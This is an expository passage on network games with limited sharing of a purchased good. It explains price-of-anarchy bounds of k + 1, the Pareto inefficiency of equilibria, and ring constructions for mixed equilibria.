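The price of anarchy is k + 1. On a complete network, all but k players may buy and name the same k abstainers. With 60 players and k = 2, this gives 58 buyers where 20 would be enough. The ratio can't exceed k + 1, since at most n players buy and at least n/(k + 1) buyers are needed. Every pure equilibrium of the ordinary game on an undirected network is Pareto efficient, but an equilibrium with limited sharing need not be. In an example from Gerke and colleagues with five players who are all neighbors and k = 2, three players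 may buy and name the other two. If two of the buyers instead name the other three players between them, the third buyer can stop buying and nobody is worse off.

For mixed equilibria, we measure a player's cost by how far its expected payoff falls short of 1. No player's cost exceeds p in equilibrium, because any player can buy at cost p. The total is therefore at most pn, while serving everybody costs at least pn/(k + 1), so the ratio is again at most k + 1. Deligkas and colleagues prove that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to k + 1 even for the cheapest mixed equilibrium. For k = 1, this happens in long one-way rings with an odd number of players. In a ring of 61, every player randomizes in equilibrium and has a cost of p, for a total of 61p, but 31 buyers could serve everyone at a cost of 31p.

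For larger k, the construction replaces each player in the ring with a group of k + 1 players, each of whom can lend to all but one player in the next group. With k = 2 and 21 groups, the 63 players have a total expected cost of 63p in every equilibrium, though 22 buyers would be enough. The price of stability is higher here than for pure equilibria because it also covers networks like these, which have no pure equilibrium.
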